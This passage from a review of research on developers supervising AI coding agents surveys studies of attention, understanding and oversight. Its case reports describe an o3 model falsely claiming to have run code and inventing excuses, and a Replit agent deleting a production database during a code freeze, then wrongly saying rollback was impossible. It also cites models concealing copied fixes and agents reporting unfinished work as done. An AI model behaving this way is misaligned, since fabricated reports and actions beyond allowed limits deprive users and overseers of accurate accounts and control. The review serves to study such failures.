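Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed engineers' attention fade within a single session. Four engineers at a software company in the Philippines used an agent called Cline to write a script that would find a particular spreadsheet and copy data from it. The task did not involve debugging. All four engaged closely with the task during planning, and most read the plan carefully. Once Cline was writing and running code, two of them looked around the room until there was something to review.

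Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarise what the first function did. The failure to summarise is more worrying, since plenty of programmers couldn't say how many functions were in code they wrote last week.

The engineer who said "I'm not reading all of that" still noticed inconsistencies in the output and made Cline correct them. He was judging the spreadsheet rather than the code, which works well for the spreadsheet in front of him but gives him little idea of what the script will do with an unusual one.

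*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), a larger study, measured understanding more carefully. Its method, "Say, Do, Understand", compares what developers ask an agent, what they do on screen, and what they can explain afterwards. In March 2026, ten experienced developers spent up to two and a quarter hours using GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add features to a golf-tournament application of about 67,000 lines that none of them had seen before. They could run the researchers' 136 tests whenever they liked, but couldn't see the test code. Afterwards they explained their process and how their solution worked. Three AI models then used the researchers' criteria to mark the solution explanations against the code the developers had produced.

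One developer passed 112 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding. The developer explained, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding. The other eight were either above the middle of the group on both measures or below it on both.

The four developers who did well on both measures spent only 1.5% of their time looking at source code and about a quarter of it watching the agent work. They also checked the running application more than anyone else. They may have learned how the code worked by watching the agent build it, or developers who already understand what is going on may find an agent more interesting to watch.

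The five developers with the lowest understanding scores asked the agent to check its work in 21.9% of their prompts, compared with 15.2% for the other five, but spent less time running tests themselves. *Programming by Chat* could count only the requests, which would have been a misleading guide to who was checking among these ten developers.

Qiao and colleagues also labelled prompts in which developers gave their own diagnosis, a category missing from *Programming by Chat*. These were most common among the four developers who did badly on both tests and understanding, making up 10.8% of their prompts. This may be because people who are stuck have more to diagnose. Either way, forming hypotheses wasn't enough for them to succeed at the task.

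### Novices who lead and novices who follow

Only one of these studies, *Who's the Leader?* (Bo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), is devoted entirely to debugging. Its participants, eight university students who knew some machine learning but weren't experts, had an hour to fix a script that trains a model to predict whether a person has a high income. The script had three planted problems: the model was so complex that it memorised its training examples, the data hadn't been shuffled before being split into training and test sets, and high earners were rare in the data.

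The students could ask ChatGPT (the 4o-mini model) anything, but it couldn't run the script. For each exchange, the researchers recorded whether the student was *leading*, by asking specific questions based on a plan, or *led*, by asking an open question like "What is wrong with this code?" and following its suggestions. Four of the five best performers led at least half the time.

Taking the lead didn't help students when their idea was wrong. One student asked for code to rescale the input data, which this type of model doesn't need, and ChatGPT supplied it without objecting. Vessey's overconfident novices might have reconsidered a bad idea if they got stuck on it, but a student whose AI supplies the code can go on to implement it.

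Running the script themselves didn't always help the students either. Many weren't sure which numbers mattered, such as whether to look at performance on the training data or the test data. The original script scored 0.16 on data the students hadn't seen, and the best possible score was about 0.32. The students' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the script worse.

These scores closely followed the students' results on a machine learning quiz they took beforehand (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). With eight students and five quiz questions, the exact figure means little. But it makes sense that someone needs to know the subject to tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

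The studies differ in how much they reveal about who did each part of the work.

| Study | Who formed hypotheses | Who ran the program | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Not reported | The developer and the agent | The developer |
| Huang and colleagues | Not reported, even for the three debugging tasks | The developer and the agent | The developer, using the screen, test output or a debugger |
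| Catalan and colleagues | Nobody was looking for a bug | The agent | The agent, then the engineer from the output |
| Bo and colleagues | The student when leading, mostly ChatGPT otherwise | The student | The student, then the researchers on unseen data |
| Qiao and colleagues | Developers in some prompts; the agent's were not recorded | The developer and the agent | The researchers' tests, alongside the developer's own checks |

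The gaps are mostly in the hypotheses column. This is unfortunate, because it is especially hard to tell from logs where a hypothesis came from, and an observer listening to someone think aloud has a good chance of finding out.

None of these studies gave novices and experienced developers the same bug and the same tool, so they can't show how large the difference is. They do suggest that years of experience are the wrong measure. The experienced professionals included the developer who passed 112 tests without understanding the code, the one who couldn't judge Go code, and the three in Huang's study who let the agent direct the work. On unfamiliar work, professionals delegated more to the agent and judged its output more by results, somewhat as the novices did. This fits Anthropic's finding that people who know the subject of a task are more likely to succeed. But the professionals still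 had general habits to rely on, such as opening a debugger or refusing to install something they didn't recognise.

### Do professionals still control their agents?

Huang's observations ended in October 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. The developers in Kumar's study often debugged by hand partly because the agent was bad at it. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) reported that by October 2026, leading models located faults in its test programs with close to the highest possible accuracy. Given the choice, the models rarely stepped through a program in a debugger and instead ran short pieces of code or worked from the source alone. Real projects are messier than test programs, but developers now have much less reason to debug by hand.

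The best recent field study is Park, Arvi and colleagues' *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026). They watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise. They started from Sheridan's older account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. The developers' diagrams led them to a different list: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update the instructions and notes that agents use on later tasks.

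Developers insisted that waiting for the agent was different from monitoring it. While the agent worked, some planned another task, and one said, "or I just watch YouTube". Another read the agent's messages for a while, did something else, then came back and stopped the agent if things looked wrong.

These stages don't separate finding a cause from writing a fix, so we can't tell from the study who formed the hypotheses. One participant's description sounds much like the symptom reports in *Programming by Chat*: "I just tell it there's a bug, and it usually fixes it." Developers still judged the results. One checked how many tests passed, then tried the feature by hand, more or less at random.

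Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026 and found that reviewing was the part of supervision that developers handed to other agents most extensively. Some had models from different companies check one another's work, and some looked at a change only after several rounds of this. Others set up *hooks*, small programs that run automatically at fixed points, such as one that runs the most relevant test after every edit and sends any failure back to the agent. A hook is a fairly strong form of control because the human chooses the check in advance and the agent can't skip it, but a hook that runs a test can catch only the errors that the test detects.

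The people in these discussions are probably more interested in supervision than most, since the researchers picked the threads with the most detail about it. A survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026, gives a broader picture (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). In it, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But 69% agreed that reading code line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produce, and 41% often found missing or broken parts in work that agents had reported as finished.

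The survey also separated reviewing code from approving actions, such as running a command or opening a file. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant. In debugging, a developer who reads every changed line and approves commands without looking closely knows how the agent changed the program but may have little idea how it tested its explanation of the bug.

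Developers seem to be getting comfortable with handing work to agents. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), heavy users of agents were happy to delegate substantial coding tasks and much more of the decision-making than people who didn't use agents. Some developers, like the 14 interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026), also run several agents at the same time, and nobody can closely follow three streams of output at once.

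So the claim that professionals control their agents still holds in a weaker form. They mostly still decide what the agent should do, set limits, and step in when it goes off course. In Wu's survey, the most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task. But the close reading that Huang and colleagues saw in nine of 13 developers has declined. They had written that better agents might reduce the need for line-by-line review while human supervision remained necessary.

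### How far to trust what observers see

The developers in Kumar's study followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts, whereas those whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they rarely did so. Being observed may explain part of the difference. Kumar's participants were on a video call with a researcher and operating the researcher's computer, which would make it awkward to turn to something else while the agent worked. Most were also new to agents, which would make anyone watch more closely.

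Developers' admissions that they don't watch the AI are more believable than their claims of careful review, which they might exaggerate to impress a researcher. Wu's survey relies entirely on self-reports, so its figure of 57% who watch and intervene may be too high.

Thinking aloud can also change how developers debug, much as explaining a bug to the teddy bear did, so observed sessions may contain more human insight than ordinary ones.

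The sessions were also short. Park and colleagues asked for tasks that would take about 40 minutes, and Kumar and colleagues asked for tasks that would take less than an hour. These limits almost entirely exclude the longest delegated runs, where it is hardest to reconstruct what the human did.

Finally, the tools keep changing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4o-mini are long out of date, so the success rates in those studies are a poor guide to what a developer could achieve today. Kumar and colleagues argue that their findings about people should last longer, because human abilities change slowly. That is probably true of abilities such as how much unfamiliar code a person can take in during an hour, but habits can change faster. Developers who checked everything in early 2025 were working with an agent that often got things wrong, and they may have good reason to check less now.

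## What controlled experiments show

The developers in Kumar's study chose whether to work in small steps, so the study can't show how much doing so helped. An experimenter could find out by using a coin toss to decide which method each developer uses, which is called *random assignment*. This makes the two groups alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, so if one group does better by more than luck would explain, the method is the likely reason.

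Random assignment makes only the assigned groups comparable. If the experimenter then looks only at the people who succeeded, or sorts people by how they chose to use the AI, any difference in results may again come from differences between the people that existed before the experiment.

### More success with an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant inside the code editor with a more independent agent. The participants were 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week but had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the order of the tools and the type of task (data analysis, new features or bug fixes). They based the tasks on benchmark problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone.

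The students' solutions were correct 25% of the time with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. The success rate more than doubled, rising by 35 percentage points, not by 35% as Chen and colleagues write.

They also report that the agent halved the students' effort. Correct solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes of a student's time with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands, but the OpenHands average rises to 27.9 minutes when it includes time spent waiting for the agent. So the students didn't finish any sooner, but they had about a quarter of an hour free, which one of them spent "just kind of sitting there". The averages also cover only successful attempts, and many students succeeded only with the agent, so random assignment doesn't protect this comparison from selection bias.

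The OpenHands agent took over much of the debugging. Students always ran the program themselves when using Copilot, but with OpenHands they tended to ask the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed. OpenHands also saved time by installing the right version of Python and the libraries each project needed, which had little to do with finding bugs. One student spent about eight minutes on this setup with Copilot.

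Just over half the students (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than that of the agent, OpenHands. The average rating was 2.45 on a scale from 1 (strongly favoured Copilot) to 5 (strongly favoured OpenHands). This is weak evidence, since a preference at least this strong would appear about 7% of the time if students had no real preference. The students were also judging their own understanding, and they knew Copilot well but had only just started using OpenHands. One student preferred Copilot because "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand the changes".

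### Fewer errors, less practice at debugging

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion, and it tested participants' understanding instead of asking them about it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half were randomly assigned a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

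The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper gives the gap as 17%, meaning percentage points, but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. Either gap is large for a task of about half an hour. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and became better at debugging by resolving them. This is plausible, but they hadn't planned to break down the results by question type, and they randomized only who had AI, so how many errors people ran into was not controlled.

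The quiz results support Bainbridge's argument about skill when developers are learning something new. They don't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Measuring that loss would take months.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
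|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

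The people in the bottom row, who worked much like someone who pastes errors into a chat and tries out the fixes, were the slowest and learned the least. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. Asking questions may have preserved their learning, but according to Anthropic's summary, this part of the study doesn't establish a causal link. Nobody assigned these patterns, so the people who asked good questions may have been the ones who were going to understand Trio anyway, and the people who kept asking for fixes may have been the ones who were badly lost.

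### Making people explain the code first

Testing whether engaging with the code helps requires making a randomly chosen group do it. Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, with 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses.

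One experiment randomly assigned 78 people to three groups of 26. The first group had no AI, and the second used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely in the Cursor editor. The third used the same AI with an "explanation gate", which blocked the AI's code until they had explained how it worked. A second model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5. People who scored below 3 got guiding questions and tried again, and the average number of attempts was 2.4.

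Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and put a bug into everyone's program. The altered code no longer waited for the server to confirm an enrolment before showing it, and didn't undo the display if the request failed, so a course could appear on the screen and vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

| | No AI | Free use of AI | AI with explanation gate |
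|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Failed to fix the bug | 8 of 26 | 20 of 26 | 10 of 26 |

Of the people who used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 38% of those who had to explain the code (the paper rounds this to 39%). The true difference is unlikely to be zero, but with groups this small it could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points.

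The abstract gives failure rates for the two AI groups but not for the group without AI, which had the lowest rate, 31%. However, that group's applications were less complete, so there may have been less code to search.

The gate helped people fix this bug, but it may not have taught them much about the rest of their program. Whenever it appeared, participants had to explain how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to what the program remembers and displays, and the bug was in a state update. One of the paper's examples of a passing explanation even describes waiting for the database to confirm before updating the list of courses. Participants had therefore practised explaining what later broke, and 64% of those in the gate group who fixed the bug said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. A bug in a different part of the program, such as the check for clashing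 timetables, would have been a fairer test.

The gate group also spent 16 minutes longer building the application, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing down may have helped regardless of the explanations. A fourth group that had to wait without explaining anything would have shown whether the delay alone helped.

The six people who used AI freely and fixed the bug had asked for an explanation 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. This matches Shen and Tamkin's patterns and has the same weakness, since these people also chose how to use the AI.

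Free use of AI nearly halved building time in this experiment, but saved little or no time for the people learning Trio in Shen and Tamkin's. The difference is probably due in part to the tools. Cursor could insert code with a click, whereas some of Shen and Tamkin's participants spent up to 11 minutes of a 35-minute task on their questions to the assistant.

Experiments outside programming have found similar harm to learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse once the AI was removed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises the wider research as showing that AI can improve people's performance while they are using it but leave their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The outcome depends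 a lot on how the interaction works.

The 77% is probably a poor forecast of how many bugs will go unfixed, because developers will normally have the AI when a bug appears, and a current agent would likely find a missing wait very quickly. But someone who can't find the bug without AI will also struggle to tell whether the AI has found it.

### Taking a partner's word for it

People may also understand less because they question an AI less than they would question a colleague. Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, randomly assigned 19 computer science students to work either in pairs without AI (six pairs) or alone with Copilot (seven students). They had 45 minutes to fill in the missing parts of a small password manager. Partners talked to each other, and the students working alone thought aloud.

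Welter and colleagues divided the talk into episodes, each beginning when someone needed or offered knowledge, and labelled how each one ended. An episode ended in *assimilation* if the person showed that they understood, and in *trust* if they accepted something without fully understanding it. Trust accounted for 28% of episodes with Copilot and 12% of those in human pairs. The researchers conclude that people accept Copilot's suggestions with less scrutiny than a human partner's.

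Pairs averaged 35 episodes per session and Copilot users 18. Multiplying these by the shares gives about four episodes of trust per session for the pairs and five for the Copilot users, so the two groups took things on trust about as often. But the pairs had about 22 episodes that ended in understanding, and the Copilot users only 10. Part of this difference is that two people working together have to talk. The pairs also got sidetracked in about one episode in eight, which almost never happened with Copilot.

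Trust was sometimes justified. Most of the Copilot users forgot that the program needed a particular line to save changes to the database. Copilot often suggested it, and after seeing it in one function, people realised that the others needed it too. In the paper's main example of trust, a student who is unsure about this line decides to try it, reasoning that "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." The labels depend on what people said, not on whether the suggestion was correct, so the study measures how readily people accept suggestions but not how many mistakes get through.

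Only about one in twenty episodes concerned a bug. When something broke, people tended to look for a solution more than a cause, and some deleted the code and rewrote it.

The study is small, and one person labelled all the sessions, with four others checking a sample. It also used a very old version of Copilot, which ran on Codex, an early code-writing model, and had no chat, so students had no easy way to ask why a line was there. Today's assistants can answer such questions at length, which could help students understand the code better or make them more likely to trust a fluent explanation.

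### Reading an agent's trace

If people could easily see what an agent did, they might not need to rely on its own account. An agent's *execution trace*, the record of its commands, edits and results, is usually a long text log. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that draws the trace as a chart. Each step is a node, failed steps are red, and pointing at a node shows its details and output.

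Twenty people who had used coding agents tested the chart. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about ten recorded sessions, such as where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Everyone saw five sessions as charts and five as ordinary logs, and was randomly assigned one of two versions of the questionnaire. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with the charts and 76% with the logs. They took 44 seconds per question with the charts, compared with 100 seconds with the logs.

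A developer can glance at a red node on the chart instead of searching a log, much as a pilot in Hutchins's cockpit can glance at a speed bug, a marker on the airspeed dial.

But the chart shows only failed steps in red. If the choir's agent ran its worthless test on a UTC server, the command would succeed and the step would appear as an ordinary node. Participants could also tell what to look for from the questions, which VibeTrace's own developers wrote, and someone supervising an agent usually gets no such hint.

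VibeTrace also lets the user go back to an earlier step and continue from there with new instructions. Yan and colleagues have much less evidence that this helps people steer the agent. Eight experienced users tried the whole system and rated it highly, but there was no comparison group without it. In a separate benchmark test, an agent that had learned from earlier corrections solved 68% of problems instead of 65%, but a program rather than a person made those corrections, using the benchmark's tests to find out when the agent was wrong.

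One of the eight users had asked an agent to compare two designs and write up the results as a web page, but the page never appeared. He opened the three red nodes and read the errors. He then skipped the steps between them and went to the closing summary, where the agent reported that it had lacked the tool for writing files. He had read the errors himself but relied on the agent for the diagnosis. This was probably a sensible use of his time, and the errors fit the agent's explanation.

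Other designers have tried different ways to make traces readable. *Agent ATO* (2026) sorts an agent's steps into searching, reading, writing and running, and lays them out on a timeline so that users can compare several attempts. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) converts traces into structured explanations of what went wrong, and reports that these did better in a human evaluation than a general-purpose model's explanations. An explanation is easier to follow than a log, but somebody may also need to check that it is correct.

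### Would anyone notice a false report?

None of these coding experiments gave people a false report from an agent and recorded whether they believed it. Chen and colleagues graded the finished code. Shen and Tamkin asked debugging questions about code in a quiz. Sankaranarayanan's participants knew that their program had a bug, and Yan's knew from the question what to look for, whereas in ordinary work much of the difficulty is suspecting that something is wrong.

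The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. One experiment, discussed below under oversight, tests whether people stop an agent from running dangerous commands. Sankaranarayanan also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The consultants could not tell in advance which tasks the AI would get wrong.

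The coding experiments lasted two hours or less and mostly involved code or libraries that were new to the participants. Developers who know a project well might follow an agent's work more easily, and might notice a suspicious result without looking for one. The use of older models is a more difficult limitation. Chen and colleagues chose tasks that OpenHands couldn't solve alone, so the human's contribution mattered. Current agents could probably solve many of those tasks alone, so a correct solution would be weak evidence of what the person contributed. Better agents also make fewer of the errors that Shen and Tamkin think people learn from.

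A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give developers an agent's reports on real bug fixes, including some false reports. They would randomly assign developers to see only the report, the report with the commands' output, or the report with output from before and after the fix. The developers wouldn't know how many reports were false, and some of the false ones would have to come from sessions in which every command succeeded.

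As in Woods's model of the human as a filter, the researchers would need to count both the true and the false reports that people accepted. Otherwise they could judge a display successful even if it made developers waste time rechecking fixes that worked.

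## Case reports of sessions in which claims and facts came apart

People sometimes catch an AI making a false report during ordinary work or testing, and a few have published the details. These accounts examine individual claims closely enough to show what each was based on and how someone found out it was false.

### Code that never ran

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested OpenAI's o3 model shortly before its release (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, 2025). The model had no tool for running code, yet it often wrote that it had run programs for people. In one conversation, a tester asked it for a large random prime number.

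| What o3 claimed | What supported the claim | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| It had used Python to generate the number and test it | Nothing | The model had no way to run Python |
| The number was prime | The imaginary test | Arithmetic: the number wasn't prime |
| It had found a real prime but made a slip when copying it | Nothing | There was no Python output to copy |
| It couldn't recover the real prime because it had closed Python | Nothing | There was no Python session to close |

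Checking the arithmetic showed that the number wasn't prime, but it couldn't rule out the model's excuse, because a real program followed by a copying mistake could have produced the same wrong number. To reject the excuse, the tester had to know what the model had access to. An ordinary user might not know this, especially since the released o3 could run code inside ChatGPT. In another conversation, the model claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the results into its answer, which no version of o3 could do.

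Transluce first noticed the behaviour in conversations between people and the model. It then had AI investigators hold more than a thousand conversations designed to draw out false claims about running code, and used an AI tool to search the transcripts. Older models in the same series also made such claims, and did so more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Because the investigators were looking for false claims, their conversations don't measure how often ordinary users met one.

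Transluce offered several explanations. Language models generally invent things, and they tend to go along with a user who assumes they can run code. OpenAI had also trained these models to reach correct answers, which may reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance. If their training often included a code tool, they may have acted as if they had one even when they didn't.

The model may also have made up excuses because it could see its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it. These models reason in private before they answer, and the set-up discarded that reasoning before the next message. When the tester asked how the model had found the number, it could either admit that it couldn't tell or make up a plausible history. This would not explain why a model would claim to have run code in its first answer. Transluce had no access to o3's training, so these explanations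 remained hypotheses.

More recent models do much better on similar tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts that required tools they didn't have, such as a database connection. Mythos Preview avoided inventing tools or results 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out an imaginary command and its imaginary output. Mythos Preview still made something up in about 76 of the 500 cases, though the prompts were chosen to tempt it.

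Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an automated check on models with tools. The check compared the final reports that models gave during training with what they had done. On tasks shared by several models, it found a contradiction in 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's attempts and 0.59% of Opus 4.6's. Anthropic built the check to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably missed some false reports from both models.

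A report can also mislead without containing anything false. Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which the solution was already in the project files, for example in a newer copy of the same library. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used this solution without telling the user. A user who reads that the bug is fixed would naturally assume the agent worked out the cause, when it may only have copied the fix.

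OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken a shortcut. Such a confession could have reduced the arithmetic Transluce's tester had to do. But it would still be a self-report, so someone would have to measure how often confessions are accurate.

### "It said it was impossible"

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build and run software in the browser. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without permission, but the agent deleted the app's production database, which held business contacts.

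Lemkin then faced a typical debugging question, though this wasn't a debugging session in the usual sense. He had to work out what state the system was in and whether he could return it to its previous state.

| Claim | Who made it | What supported it | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had deleted the production data | The agent and Lemkin | The data were missing | Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
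| A rollback couldn't restore the database | The agent | No known attempt | Lemkin ran the rollback and it worked |
| Every earlier version of the database was gone | The agent | No known check | The data came back, and Replit had backups |

In posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent had told him a rollback was "impossible in this case", and then that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Vanlightly, a software blogger, notes that Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice.

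The agent had far more access than o3, including to the live database. It accurately reported that it had deleted the data. Its false claim was about something it apparently hadn't tried.

Trying a rollback throws away everything that has happened since the saved version. Checking the documentation first was easier. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide stated that a rollback covers "any database changes". Documentation can be wrong too, but the contradiction was a good reason to test the agent's claim before giving up on the data.

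The agent wrongly reported that the data were gone for good. This kind of error may be harder to catch than a false report of success, which is the usual worry about agents. A user who hears "it's fixed" will probably open the app and see whether it works, but a user who believes the data are gone has no reason to keep looking and may start rebuilding the database by hand.

Press accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on how. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* (blogs.ua.es) quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, that credits Replit with the recovery. In his own post, which is the closest evidence, Lemkin credits the rollback.

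The agent's false claim that the changes could not be rolled back was also repeated after it had been corrected. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes a statement that Masad made on 20 July, two days after Lemkin announced that the rollback had worked. The article still describes Lemkin as having "no ability to roll back the changes", then soon afterwards reports that Replit had backups, so a reader with only this article could not tell which statement was correct.

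According to Fortune, Lemkin saw two possible explanations for the agent's false claim about the rollback: the agent had made the answer up, or it didn't know what the platform could do. Masad's statement supports the second, since he said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation and that Replit had changed it to search the documentation. Several headlines called the claim a lie, though this evidence doesn't establish that. The agent admitted "a catastrophic error in judgment" in an apology, but the apology is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, because it is another self-report from the system that had just been wrong about the rollback.

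Masad called the deletion "unacceptable". Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollbacks, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Separate databases would prevent this kind of deletion even if the agent ignored its instructions, but they wouldn't stop it from giving wrong advice about recovery. The change to how it searches documentation therefore matters too.

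### Six hours of "that doesn't make sense"

In the other published case, the human contributed mainly by rejecting explanations. The developer of The Wheel, a privacy-focused app with an AI chat, saw a new user receive information that seemed to belong to someone else. The Wheel's *Debugging With AI Is Still a Human Process* describes the six hours that followed and quotes the transcript. The developer sent 51 messages and the AI sent 345. The AI wrote all the code, in three pull requests (proposed sets of changes).

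The cause was in a *prompt template*, the fixed text that the app sends to its own language model along with the user's input. The template contained examples about named children, and the model had treated those examples as facts about the new user.

| Claim | Who made it | What supported it | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database had returned another user's data | The AI, after the developer reported a leak | The new user's chat, logs and code | The developer knew that the app isolated each user's data, and asked for a check |
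| The browser had kept old data after someone logged out | The AI | A plausible reading of the code | The developer knew that the app loads these facts afresh for each chat |
| Deleting the examples was a minor clean-up | The AI | It considered the main investigation finished | The developer recognised the examples as the cause |
| The names were now out of the way | The AI, by its edit | It had removed them from the examples | It had listed the same names in code comments |

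The developer counted about 15 of these redirections, nearly a third of the messages. Some were very short, and sometimes the developer just pressed Escape to stop the AI from finishing a wrong answer.

The AI searched six hours of server logs in seconds, followed the data through several parts of the system, and found the line that caused the problem. It also noticed that the app had retrieved four facts for a user who had saved only one, which was a real clue. The developer thinks the work would have taken days without the AI.

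The developer's objections were based on how the app was supposed to work, not on observations of what it did. "They shouldn't persist" describes the design, and a bug is a place where a program departs from its design. If the browser really had been keeping old data, the same objection would have led the AI away from the right answer. Asking the AI to check the isolation layer was a safer way to redirect it, because the developer was using an expectation to decide what to observe rather than as a substitute for observing.

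The developer also started the AI on the wrong track by calling the problem a critical data leak in the opening message, and the AI then looked for a leak between users. Unlike Vessey's overconfident novices, this developer abandoned a wrong first guess. It probably helped that they knew the app well enough to see that the evidence didn't fit.

The developer also decided how serious the problem was. When the AI described a "nuanced partial failure", they replied that it was a complete one. Running the program could not have settled this, because it depends on what users of a private app are entitled to expect. Afterwards, the developer banned real personal data from examples, which suggests that the examples may have contained some. If so, a stranger's details had reached a new user, though not through the database.

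The same judgement shaped the repair. The AI was ready to swap in other common names, but the developer wanted names that nobody could mistake for real children's, and chose members of the 1986 Mets baseball team. The developer then had the AI add an automatic check that runs on every change and warns about any other names.

This account comes only from the developer, who turned out to be right. The developer doesn't name the AI model, quotes only a few of the 15 redirections, and doesn't say whether any of the others were mistaken. They also don't describe repeating the new user's chat without the examples, which would have been the most direct test of the cause. The claim that the AI never doubted its own explanation therefore rests on the developer's reading of a transcript that others can't check in full.

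APIANT, a company that connects business software, reports a similar case. A customer's $8,400 sale, split across three payment methods, had appeared in another system as a single $400 deal. The company advertises its account of the session as including "the moment a human memory beat the machine". This could well be accurate, but the company also has an interest in attracting readers to its blog.

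### When the agent simply fixes the bug

Many sessions go well. In thoughtbot's *Human vs Machine*, a developer at a software consultancy fixed a bug in a web application and then had Claude fix the same bug. Each produced a working fix and a test in less than half an hour. The most serious complaint in the excerpted exchange was about a variable named "b", which Claude renamed "checkbox" when the developer asked for something clearer. The developer preferred their own solution, but admitted to being sceptical of generative AI and confident in their own skills.

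The human also found the cause, so this case doesn't show an agent succeeding where people had failed. A convincing example would need a record of what people had already tried, and runs showing that the failure occurred before the agent's repair and not after it. Otherwise, "the agent found what we had missed" might only mean that nobody had looked very hard.

If an agent finds a missed cause, names the line and explains how it produces the failure, the human can often check the explanation in a few minutes, even if finding the line would have taken all day. Checking a report that everything now works is much harder.

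### What would have exposed each error sooner

Requiring agents to attach command output to their reports would have immediately shown that o3's claims were unsupported, because there was no output to attach.

It would have helped Lemkin less directly. The output could have confirmed the deletion, but the AI made its claim about the rollback without attempting one. He would have had to notice that this claim lacked evidence, while the rest of the report was alarming and true.

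In The Wheel's session, more output might not have helped. The AI had real logs and real code but drew the wrong conclusions from them, and it had no reason to find those conclusions surprising. A written description of the architecture might have given it one, but the developer says the AI already had access to such documentation. The AI still needed to connect the relevant part to the theory it was pursuing.

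The same habit appears in Anthropic's own use of its models. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the company's review of 886 real sessions with Claude Mythos 5, in which the model sometimes presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Lemkin's agent could have made a similarly easy check by looking in the quick-start guide.

### Why the published cases are mostly failures

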